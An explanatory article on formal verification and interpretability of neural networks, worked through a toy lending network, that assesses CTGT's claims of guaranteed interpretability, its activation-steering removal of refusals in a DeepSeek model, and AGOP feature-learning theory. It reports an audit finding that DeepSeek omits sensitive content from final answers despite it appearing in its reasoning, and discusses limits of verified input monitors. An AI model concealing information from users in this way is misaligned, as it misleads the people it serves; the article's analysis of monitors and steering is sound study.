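# Mathematically verifiable interpretability and post-hoc explainer models: what can be guaranteed about a neural network

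## What can be proved about a neural network, and what an explainer model is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fixed during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies and public bodies use neural networks to recognise objects in photographs, detect malicious software, decide on credit applications and write text. Anyone with access to a network can read its numbers, but there may be billions of them, and reading them does not explain why the network approved one credit application and refused another.

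Researchers in formal verification prove statements about what a neural network will output. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, try to explain to people how a network arrives at its outputs. A verification result is a proof, while an explanation is usually an approximation tested on examples. In October 2024 the startup CTGT claimed to explain neural networks with mathematical guarantees and without training a second model to interpret them, which combines the aims of both fields. Evaluating such a claim requires some vocabulary and, ideally, a network small enough to work through by hand.

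### A network small enough to check by hand

Mathematically, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents it as a graph in which every node performs one simple operation. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants, called weights, and add up the results. Others apply a nonlinear activation function, without which each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of its inputs. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that the inner nodes compute for a given input are the network's activations.

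The following toy network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network's decision is "yes" when y exceeds 0.5. Suppose a lender uses it, where x1 is an applicant's income and x2 is their debt, both rescaled. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.2), one unit receives 0.7 and the other 0.1, so y is 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 and the decision is "yes".

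### From one output to a proof

That calculation answers the question for one applicant. If the income and debt figures may each be wrong by 0.1, infinitely many inputs are possible, so testing cannot cover them all. Formal verification means proving by computation that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The specification is the precise statement of that property and set. Its precondition defines the inputs (here x1 between 0.8 and 1.0, x2 between 0.1 and 0.3), and its postcondition defines what must be true of the output (y exceeds 0.5). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. Each test in the contest consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit.

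Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a proof. It replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network one operation at a time. The difference x1 − x2 ranges from 0.5, when income is lowest and debt is highest, to 0.9, when income is highest and debt is lowest. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and doubling gives 1.0 and 1.8. The other unit receives x1 + x2 − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and ReLU raises the lower limit to 0. Adding the two contributions puts y between 1.0 and 2.1. Every output on the set therefore exceeds 0.5, so the decision is always "yes". The limits 1.0 and 2.1 are certified bounds, which are limits proved for all inputs in a set rather than estimated from samples.

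The true range of y on this set is narrower, from 1.1 to 1.9. For y to equal 1.0, an applicant would have to have x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 for the first unit, and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 for the other. No applicant can meet both conditions, because 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units using the same two inputs. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

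So the statement "y exceeds 1.05" is true of every applicant in the set, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. The method can only return "unknown", because 1.05 lies between its lower bound of 1.0 and its upper bound of 2.1.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can either prove any property it is given or find a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) explains the standard remedy, which is to split the input set whenever the bounds are inconclusive and bound each piece separately. In the toy network, one well-placed cut is enough. The lower bound on y is 1.08 where x2 lies between 0.10 and 0.26, and 1.06 where x2 lies between 0.26 and 0.30. These two pieces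 cover the whole set, so y exceeds 1.05 everywhere in it. If a good cut isn't known in advance, repeatedly halving the range of x2 proves the property in three rounds. If the same procedure is applied to the false claim that y exceeds 1.2, it eventually closes in on a counterexample at the corner (0.8, 0.3), where y is 1.1.

Of the two properties, soundness is the one that makes a result a guarantee. Completeness, in the weaker sense some researchers use, is not enough. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a method complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none meets this definition, even if its search is careless. Ladner and colleagues also prioritize soundness in scoring the competition, awarding ten points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample,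 nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

A verifier can have bugs even if the method it implements is sound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark made to catch such bugs. Every property in it is false, and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, so a verifier that reports a proof is probably faulty. A proof also normally assumes exact real arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues show that it may not hold for the deployed program, which uses rounded arithmetic.

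Size also limits what can be proved, because the computation a proof requires can rise steeply with the size of the network and of the input set. The benchmark networks in the 2025 verification contest ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and other trained constants) to 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean it was verified. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

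### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A lender who says "we can prove how our model works" might mean any of four things. The table lists them for the toy network.

| Statement | Example | What settles it | What is left to human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model produced this output | At (0.9, 0.2), y is 1.5 | Running the model again, or a cryptographic proof for someone who cannot | Whether this model and this input are the relevant ones |
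| This model's output has property P on set S | y exceeds 0.5 for x1 from 0.8 to 1.0 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3 | A proof or a counterexample | Whether P and S capture what people care about |
| This explanation matches the model on S | 2(x1 − x2) stays within 0.3 of y on the same set | A proof or a counterexample, once "matches" has a definition | Whether that definition, and that S, are good enough |
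| This explanation means what its label says | The unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) represents "ability to repay" | Evidence about borrowers, and agreement on the term | The claim itself |

A statement about a network's output is the easiest kind to establish and the least informative. It applies to only one input and doesn't explain why the network produced that output.

Formal verification mainly proves statements about a chosen property of a network, and the weak point of these statements is the choice of property. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so researchers verify narrower properties that they can write down. In his aviation example, a network scores possible steering commands and the system carries out the one with the lowest score. The informal requirement is that the aircraft should not react to an intruder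 that is far away. The formal specification is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and the speeds of the two aircraft lie in certain ranges. A proof of this specification does not show that doing nothing gets the lowest score, and it does not cover an intruder at 50,000 feet. Albarghouthi and others in his field think that writing specifications is harder than verifying them.

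A claim that an explanation matches a model is incomplete until it names the set of inputs on which they match. Suppose the lender tells applicants that the score is twice the gap between income and debt, 2(x1 − x2). On the set around (0.9, 0.2), one can prove that this rule omits only the second unit's contribution, which is at most 0.3, and that it always gives the same decision as the network. But for an applicant at (0.9, 0.9), the network outputs 0.8, a "yes", while the rule gives 0, a "no". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes such a set in its definition of a match for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. The circuit's output must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output at every point of a continuous set of inputs.

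Most work on explanations relies on something weaker, a score on examples. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the usual definition of this score, called fidelity, as the share of a set of examples on which the explanation and the model agree. If applicants were spread evenly over all possible incomes and debts, the lender's rule would agree with the network on about 86 per cent of them. The disagreements all involve applicants with an income above 0.5 and a debt at most 0.25 below it, whom the network approves and the rule refuses. Sampling can support a statistical guarantee. If 300 random applicants produced no disagreement, we could be 95 per cent confident that the rule and the network disagree on fewer than 1 in 100. But the guarantee would apply only to applicants drawn in the same way, and it would not rule out any particular exception.

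An explanation can also match the network's outputs without describing how the network calculates them. For every applicant whose income is at least as high as their debt, y equals the larger of 2x1 − 2x2 and 3x1 − x2 − 1, yet no unit in the network computes 3x1 − x2 − 1. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, a match with what the model does, from explanatory faithfulness, a match with the mechanism inside. Claims about mechanism can be mathematical too, provided that they are explicit. For example, "switching off the second unit changes no decision on this set" is provable because the first unit alone contributes at least 1.0.

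An explanation is faithful, in the general sense, if it matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithful explanations with plausible ones, which convince their readers. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all in this case. A test of faithfulness must be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a well-known failure, in which some explanation methods give the same result after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, so the result cannot have been about the model.

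The algebra shows that one unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2), but no calculation on the network can settle whether this quantity deserves the name "ability to repay". That depends on what happens to borrowers and on what people mean by the phrase. A lender could test part of the claim mathematically by collecting examples of people who could and could not repay and measuring how well the unit separates them, but somebody has to choose the examples. A faithful explanation does not settle the question either. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, and that a scientific model can predict well without working the way the phenomenon works.

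### Explainers, second models and monitors

A post-hoc explainer is a method for explaining the outputs of a model that has already been trained. A self-interpretable network instead produces an explanation together with its prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and describes post-hoc methods as using a "separate explainer".

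That explainer need not be a trained model. One of the oldest post-hoc methods computes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. At (0.9, 0.2) the toy network's gradient is 3 for income and −1 for debt, and finding it takes only the network and calculus. A secondary model is any trained model, other than the one being explained, that the explanation depends on. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) describes a popular way to make one: train a simple model to imitate the complicated one as closely as possible, then read the simple model. The imitation can cover all inputs or only the neighbourhood of one decision. The widely used explainers LIME and SHAP fit simple models around individual predictions. Other secondary models include replacement networks, which stand in for part of a large model so that people can read its features, and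 text generators, which can write out reasons in plain language. Jacovi and Goldberg single out generators trained on explanations written by people. Such training rewards text that sounds right to a reader and does not guarantee faithfulness.

A secondary model calls for caution because it can itself be wrong, and its errors look like facts about the original model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes a sharper objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is a strong objection to an explanation meant to cover every input, but a much weaker one when the explanation has a stated range. For example, the lender's rule 2(x1 − x2) is simpler than the network but equals its output exactly for applicants whose debt is no higher than their income and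 whose income and debt add up to no more than 1.

Avoiding a secondary model does not by itself produce a guarantee. The gradient at (0.8, 0.1) is 2 for income and −2 for debt, which differs from the gradient at (0.9, 0.2), even though both applicants belong to the same small set and get the same decision. A lender who reported only one of these gradients would mislead people about the neighbourhood without using a second model. Post-hoc methods also contradict one another on the same model, as *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) notes, whether or not they involve training. Using a secondary model does not rule out a guarantee either. Albarghouthi shows how to write "these two networks give the same answer on this set" as an ordinary specification, and a verifier can check that specification for an explainer and the model it imitates. The verifier is also an extra program,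 but its result rests on a proof it constructs, not on training.

Developers also use "second model" to mean a monitor, which watches another model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks some of them. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes an example, the safeNLP benchmark, which consists of two small sentence classifiers. One concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human, and the other concerns harmful medical advice. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 units and receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with misspellings, changed words and new phrasing, and drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains them all. The task is to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label. The designers suggest that a verified classifier could screen what users type before it reaches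 a larger language model.

Such a proof covers only the filter's behavior on inputs inside the box, so it doesn't apply to a paraphrase that falls outside the box or to the large model behind the filter. Even a perfect monitor would not explain that model. Suppose the lender adds a rule that sends every approval with a debt above 0.8 to a human reviewer. The rule catches the applicant at (0.9, 0.9), but the reviewer doesn't learn why the network approved the loan. Conversely, an explanation can be completely faithful and still stop no bad decision. A company that says its method needs no second model may therefore mean either that no trained explainer stands between the user and the network, or that no monitor has to check the network's outputs. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

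## CTGT's claim of mathematically guaranteed interpretability

Cyril Gorlla and Trevor Tuttle founded CTGT in San Francisco in mid-2024 to help large companies find and correct errors in their AI models. Gorlla had studied neural network training at the University of California San Diego, where he worked on models called Recursive Feature Machines. TechCrunch covered the company in *CTGT Aims to Make AI Models Safer* on 29 October 2024. *CTGT helps firms deploy AI with safety and transparency*, a short summary by the digital policy site Digital Watch, states the claim in its best-known form, that CTGT uses "mathematically-guaranteed interpretability techniques" instead of training additional models to oversee the AI.

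Gorlla gave his reasons in an interview from about the same time, Malik's *CTGT's Cyril Gorlla is Opening the “Black Box” for Enterprises*. He said that LIME, SHAP and "monosemanticity", by which he meant attempts to isolate individual features inside a language model, are all approximations that rely on training hundreds of proxy models to understand a primary one. This may or may not be accurate for LIME and SHAP. He said CTGT could avoid such approximations because it starts from how neural networks actually learn.

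Digital Watch's summary therefore describes the second model that CTGT avoids as a monitor, while Gorlla's interview describes it as an explainer. VentureBeat's 2025 article *CTGT wins Best Presentation Style award at VB Transform 2025*, about a prize from VentureBeat's own conference, combines the two descriptions by contrasting CTGT with interpretability products that use secondary AI systems for monitoring. It says CTGT offers "mathematically verifiable interpretability" without supplemental models, but it does not state what can be verified.

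### What the guarantee could cover

CTGT's most concrete example, in its launch post on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is a language model's paragraph about making lunch, in which the narrator spreads glue on bread. CTGT says it can determine that pizza and bread belong to the model's "food" concept and that glue should not. It adds that its technology "ensures" that glue doesn't appear in queries about food, and that this reduces hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by 80 to 90 per cent.

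No calculation can settle whether a variable inside the model represents food, because that is a question of meaning. If CTGT defined the variable and a set of texts, it could prove whether the words "pizza" and "bread" change that variable, which is a question about the computation. To prove the promise about glue, which concerns the model's outputs, CTGT would have to specify which of all possible queries are about food. The property might not be desirable anyway, since a baker who asks how to attach sugar flowers to a cake may need to hear about edible glue. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is a measurement, and if it is right, at least a tenth of the hallucinations remain.

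"Mathematically guaranteed interpretability" most naturally means that CTGT's explanations are guaranteed to match the model. To support that claim, the company would have to define what its explanations consist of, what counts as a match, how large an error it tolerates and which inputs the guarantee covers. It would then have to prove the guarantee, either for a whole class of networks or separately for each customer's network. If it relied on a theorem about a class, the customer's network would have to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a result about networks with one hidden layer, for instance, need not hold for a large language model. Exact calculation alone is not enough, since the toy network's gradient was exact but still changed from one applicant to a near neighbour.

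CTGT's launch posts and Gorlla's interviews contain no such theorem, specification or proof. In 2025 Gorlla and Tuttle wrote a paper about changing a model's behaviour, and VentureBeat's report on it describes experiments but no theorem. When Gorlla presented a new product on the forum Hacker News that December, a reader in the *Launch HN* discussion asked him to share the research publications behind it. CTGT may have a private proof, but nobody outside the company could check it or know exactly what it proves.

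### The test on a DeepSeek model

The 2025 paper concerned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model often refuses or evades questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. According to VentureBeat, Gorlla and Tuttle looked for internal variables that correspond to concepts such as "censorship trigger" and adjusted their influence while the model generated its answers. They did not change the model's weights, so a user can switch the adjustment off. The original model answered 32 of 100 sensitive queries, and the adjusted model answered 96. CTGT described the other four as extremely explicit content.

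The experiment, as described, does not require a trained explainer, which is consistent with what Gorlla had said about proxy models. The effect is also large. If the queries were a random sample of sensitive queries, the exact binomial 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 23 to 42 per cent for the original model's answer rate and about 90 to 99 per cent for the adjusted model's. These ranges are too far apart for luck to be a plausible explanation of the difference.

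But a rate measured on 100 prompts does not prove how the model will respond to others. Even a perfect score would have given an interval of 96.4 to 100 per cent, which allows up to 36 unanswered queries in every 1,000. The interval assumes random sampling, whereas researchers usually write or select such queries themselves. The model may respond differently to queries in another language or on another subject. VentureBeat does not report whether Gorlla and Tuttle kept the test queries separate from the prompts they used to find the internal variables. If they reused those prompts, the result probably overstates how well the method works.

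The toy network shows how a claim can pass every test and still be false. Suppose the lender wants to stop approving anyone with a debt above 0.7. It blames the second unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), for approvals such as the one at (0.9, 0.9), and switches it off. The score is now 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), so the network approves applicants only when their income exceeds their debt by more than 0.25. It still approves about 1 in 240 applicants with debts above 0.7, such as one at (1.0, 0.72), whose score is 0.56. If the lender tests the adjusted network on 100 random applicants from this high-debt group, there is a 66 per cent chance that it approves none of them, in which case the lender could report complete success.

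The lender can prove that the adjusted network refuses every applicant with debt above 0.8, including those nobody has tested. Income is at most 1, so the gap between income and debt is below 0.2 and the score is below 0.4, which leads to a refusal. CTGT has published no comparable proof for its adjusted language model, and one would be very hard to find because the model has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest benchmark network in the 2025 verification contest.

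CTGT's claims went beyond the 96 answers. VentureBeat's report on the paper also repeats the company's statement that its method removes 100 per cent of censorship, and its article on the prize mentions a 100 per cent response rate on sensitive queries. In Kertai's interview for the Center for Data Innovation, *5 Q’s with Cyril Gorlla, CEO of CTGT*, Gorlla said that the adjusted model had answered all 100 prompts. CTGT may have run the test again, or it may have decided that refusing the four explicit queries was not censorship. The second would be reasonable, but the 100 per cent figure would then depend on a judgement about which refusals to count.

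A response rate can also miss censorship, because a model can answer a question and leave out the important part. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an independent audit of DeepSeek, counts omissions and evasive answers as censorship, along with refusals. The auditors gave the model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Sensitive content often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or reworded in the final answer. Gorlla told Kertai that the original model gave "complete answers" about 32 per cent of the time, which suggests that CTGT tried to exclude evasions, though somebody still had to decide which answers were complete.

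No outside group appears to have replicated CTGT's test. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a separate study, investigates censorship through the internal workings of language models. CTGT's claim that the adjustment does not harm the model's reasoning, mathematics or coding is also based on the company's own testing.

### From adjusting a model to checking its answers

By the time of Kertai's interview, Gorlla was describing a rather different product, which he compared to a spell-checker for generative AI. The system sits between the model and the user, breaks each answer into claims and compares them with a "policy graph", a structured collection of the customer's verified data, rules and guidelines. If a claim breaks a rule, the system identifies the rule and rewrites or removes the claim.

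This is a monitoring layer in the ordinary sense, since it inspects a model's outputs and changes some of them before anyone reads them. CTGT's launch post had already included a video on using its platform for "Model Evaluation and Monitoring". The company could still argue that it avoids a second trained model, but that depends on how the checker works. Developers commonly use language models to split free text into claims and decide whether each one agrees with a rule. Gorlla did not tell Kertai what CTGT uses for these tasks.

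The checker also explains something different from what CTGT promised in 2024. In the Hacker News discussion, a reader asked how CTGT could apply its policies to closed models such as Claude when its method involved changing a model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot reach. Gorlla's launch post, *Launch HN* (2025), lists two techniques: intervening on a model's features and verifying answers against a graph. The graph technique can work on closed models because it needs only the text of an answer. A compliance officer can use it to find out which rule the answer broke, but not what inside the model produced the answer.

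Gorlla's main argument for the checker is that it is deterministic, while prompts and filters work only some of the time. A deterministic program always gives the same result for the same input, which is useful to an auditor, but that result may be wrong every time. The toy network is also deterministic, and it approves the applicant at (0.9, 0.9) every time. To guarantee that no false statement reaches the user, CTGT would have to show that its system extracts every claim, matches each one to the right entry and has no errors in its graph. It would also have to decide how to handle claims that the graph doesn't cover. If the system lets them through, some false ones will reach the user, and if it blocks them, it will delete true statements that nobody entered into the graph.

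The company's advertising became more absolute as the product changed. Its current Y Combinator profile, *CTGT*, promises "96.5% prevention of hallucinations" and control "with zero margin for error", and criticises standard methods for failing to deliver "mathematical certainty". The profile attributes the 96.5 per cent to benchmarks from customers' deployments. In the Hacker News launch post, Gorlla reports the same number as accuracy on HaluEval-QA, a public benchmark for hallucinations in question answering.

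A checker's prevention rate is the share of a model's errors that it stops, which is different from the model's accuracy with the checker. If a model gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000 without the checker and 965 with it, the checker has prevented 65 per cent of the errors. Even if 96.5 per cent did describe accuracy in use, 35 answers in every 1,000 would still be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with zero margin for error. VentureBeat's article on the prize also repeats the claim that CTGT enables deployments with 99.9 per cent reliability. A company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, and the article cites no such test.

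### The distillation study of 2026

CTGT was more open about a study published in July 2026. Many companies use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, and some worry that a Chinese teacher could pass on political censorship. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an American model. Gorlla explained in *Show HN* that his team then wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign in China that led to a famine, and the Holodomor, a famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from other companies scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by about 45 points between the Chinese and the non-Chinese questions. After distillation, every student's gap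 was within one point of what it had been before.

Gorlla's team released the prompts, scoring rules and code, and the weights of a smaller finance model with 20 billion parameters. Other researchers can therefore rerun the questions on models of their choice, but they can't inspect the main 120-billion-parameter student, which the team offered only through a website where visitors can try a few queries. Using other language models as judges is a little awkward for CTGT, because Rippling's *Founder spotlight*, a profile of Gorlla, dismisses having language models validate one another as a surface-level fix for high-stakes uses. But the team compared the judges' scores with 96 human scores and found a correlation of 0.948.

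Several readers on Hacker News found the result unsurprising, since the training material was about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. Gorlla replied that he had expected it too, but wanted data to support it. Semafor, which had early access to the paper, pointed out that the study covers only one teacher-student pair and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The study compares what the models write, so it does not test CTGT's claim to explain what happens inside them. Gorlla told the forum that his team next plans to examine how a model's internal geometry changes when it complies with a policy or refuses to.

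## Recursive Feature Machines and the theory of learned features

Before founding CTGT, Gorlla worked on Recursive Feature Machines, which Mikhail Belkin's group in San Diego developed along with a theory of how neural networks learn which aspects of their input matter. The theory fits Gorlla's remark about starting from how networks learn, but the idea that CTGT's product uses it is an inference from his background.

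### The average gradient outer product

The gradient describes how sensitive a network's output is at a single input. To describe its sensitivity over many inputs, one could average the gradients, but positive and negative values would cancel. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, avoids this problem. For a function f and examples x₁ to xₙ, it is

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient at example i, written as a column, and the superscript T turns the column into a row. Multiplying the column by the row gives a square matrix that contains the product of every pair of gradient components. For example, a gradient (a, b) gives a matrix with rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²). The squares on the diagonal cannot be negative, so they never cancel.

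In the toy network, the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) activates both units, and the gradient is (3, −1). The applicant at (0.2, 0.1) activates only the first unit, and the gradient is (2, −2). The outer product of the first gradient with itself has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1), and that of the second has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4). Their average, the AGOP, has rows (6.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 2.5).

For any unit vector z, zᵀ·AGOP·z is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves in the direction z. It is 6.5 if only income changes and 2.5 if only debt changes. The largest value is about 8.5, in the direction (0.86, −0.50), where income rises and debt falls. This direction is the AGOP's top eigenvector, and the largest value is its eigenvalue. In the perpendicular direction, the value is only 0.47.

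The calculation is exact and requires no secondary model, but it only covers the chosen examples, so a zero in the AGOP is not a certified bound on how the output changes away from them. Suppose the lender calculates the AGOP from applicants at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3). The gradient is (2, −2) for both, so the AGOP gives exactly zero for raising income and debt by the same amount. But if both figures rise by 0.2 for the applicant at (0.5, 0.3), the second unit switches on, y rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the refusal becomes an approval.

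### The neural feature ansatz

Let W be a network's first-layer weight matrix, with one row per unit. The matrix WᵀW measures how strongly the first layer amplifies each direction in the input. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP in a trained network. If so, training makes the first layer amplify the directions that most affect the output. The paper proposed the same for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input.

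This is the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess that researchers adopt as a working assumption. Later versions allow a power:

WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α, for some α > 0

Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. If the ansatz held exactly for a customer's network, it would connect the network's weights to its behaviour, so anyone who could calculate its gradients could work out what the first layer amplifies without seeing the weights.

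The ansatz doesn't hold for the toy network. The rows of W are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so WᵀW is twice the identity matrix and the first layer amplifies every direction equally. The AGOP's two eigenvalues are about 8.5 and 0.47, and because they differ, no positive power of the AGOP is a multiple of the identity. But the toy network was never trained, and its weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The ansatz is a claim about what training produces, so it has to be checked for each model.

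Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked it on networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 121 classification tasks. They started the first layer's weights near zero to limit the influence of the initial values. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four other tasks with celebrity photographs, such as detecting a necktie or a smile, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97.

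High correlations can be misleading when the matrices are small. In the toy network, the entries of WᵀW and the AGOP have a correlation of 0.94, even though the ansatz fails. A high correlation is better evidence when the matrices have 1,024 rows, because many more entries could differ. But measuring it in one network doesn't limit how far the two matrices can differ in a network that hasn't been checked.

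The most persuasive evidence that the AGOP is useful for interpretability comes from a network that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained to detect lipstick. It was right on 90.79 per cent of test photographs, but the AGOP indicated that the network relied mainly on the eyes. To test this, they replaced everyone's lips with one person's, which reduced accuracy by only 3.66 per cent. Replacing the eye region picked out by the AGOP reduced it by 27.22 per cent. These results support the AGOP's explanation, which the test could have refuted. They don't establish why eyes help to predict lipstick, though eye make-up is an obvious possibility.

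### How a Recursive Feature Machine works

If learning features amounts to amplifying the directions in the AGOP, a model that isn't a neural network should be able to do it too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this with a kernel machine, a much older kind of model that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Ordinary kernel machines use a fixed measure of similarity. A Recursive Feature Machine learns one, in the form of a matrix M:

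1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that every direction in the input counts equally.
2. Fit a kernel machine to the training data. The similarity between inputs x and z is exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))), where γ is a positive constant, and the prediction for x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights.
3. Calculate the AGOP of this fitted predictor over the training examples.
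4. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it such as the square root, and return to step 2.

Suppose step 3 produced the AGOP calculated above for the toy network. Take two applicants whose incomes differ by 0.1 and whose debts differ by 0.1. At the start, the distance between them is 0.14, whichever applicant has the larger debt. With the new M, it is still 0.14 if the richer applicant has the larger debt, but 0.40 if they have the smaller debt. The next kernel machine will therefore be more sensitive to the gap between income and debt.

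On the 121 tasks, Recursive Feature Machines averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kind of kernel machine without feature learning and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. They took 40 minutes to train, and the neural networks took five hours.

Neural networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, sometimes memorise the training examples long before they can solve new problems, and then improve abruptly. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with Recursive Feature Machines in *Emergence in non-neural models*, using arithmetic modulo 61. The training error was zero from the first round, but accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100 per cent. While accuracy was still near zero, the matrix M was developing a striped pattern, and neural networks trained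 on the same task developed similar patterns.

These experiments suggest that repeatedly applying the AGOP is enough to learn useful features. They do not prove that a neural network learns its features the same way, since different procedures can produce the same pattern.

### What researchers have proved

The 2022 paper proves the ansatz only in restricted settings. One proof covers almost any network in which only the first layer learns, provided that layer's weights start at zero and the network trains on a single example. Another allows many examples but only one step of training. The main theorem for deep ReLU networks assumes that the layers after the first have random, fixed weights. It holds in the limit as those layers become infinitely wide, and on average over the random weights, so it does not describe a particular trained network.

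The cleanest results concern linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another without a ReLU or other nonlinear function in between. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its gradient is the same for every input. Its AGOP is therefore W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. The layers are balanced if W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting one for the other gives

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

so W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP to the power 1/2. If the layers start out balanced, they stay balanced under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps. The ansatz then holds exactly throughout training.

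*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in a balanced linear network with L layers the exponent is 1/L. For example, a three-layer network with a single weight of 2 in each layer multiplies its input by 8. Its AGOP is 8² = 64, and the square of its first weight is 4, which is the cube root of 64. The right exponent thus depends on the network's depth, and using 1/2 for every model would give the wrong answer for most of them.

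Networks don't normally start out balanced, but Tansley and colleagues prove that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the imbalance over time. The gap between the AGOP and the Lth power of W₁ᵀW₁ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the penalty and t is the training time. They saw the same pattern when they trained networks by ordinary methods instead of gradient flow. In one five-layer example, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz, which reaches 1 when they are proportional, rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. Since the untrained network already scored above 0.9, a high score alone doesn't show that training produced the match.

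These proofs apply to linear networks, where they are least useful. A linear network with any number of layers computes the same kind of function as a single matrix, which you can find by multiplying the layers together. Its gradient is the same at every input. The toy network is harder to explain because its ReLU units switch on and off, and the theorem does not cover such units.

Tansley and colleagues also show that the ansatz can fail for nonlinear networks. Their counterexample is the function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with examples spread evenly over positive and negative values of both inputs. A network with two ReLU units and W equal to the identity computes this function exactly. WᵀW is then also the identity, but the network's AGOP approaches a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5) as the number of examples grows. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. The network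 makes no errors, so poor training cannot explain the failure.

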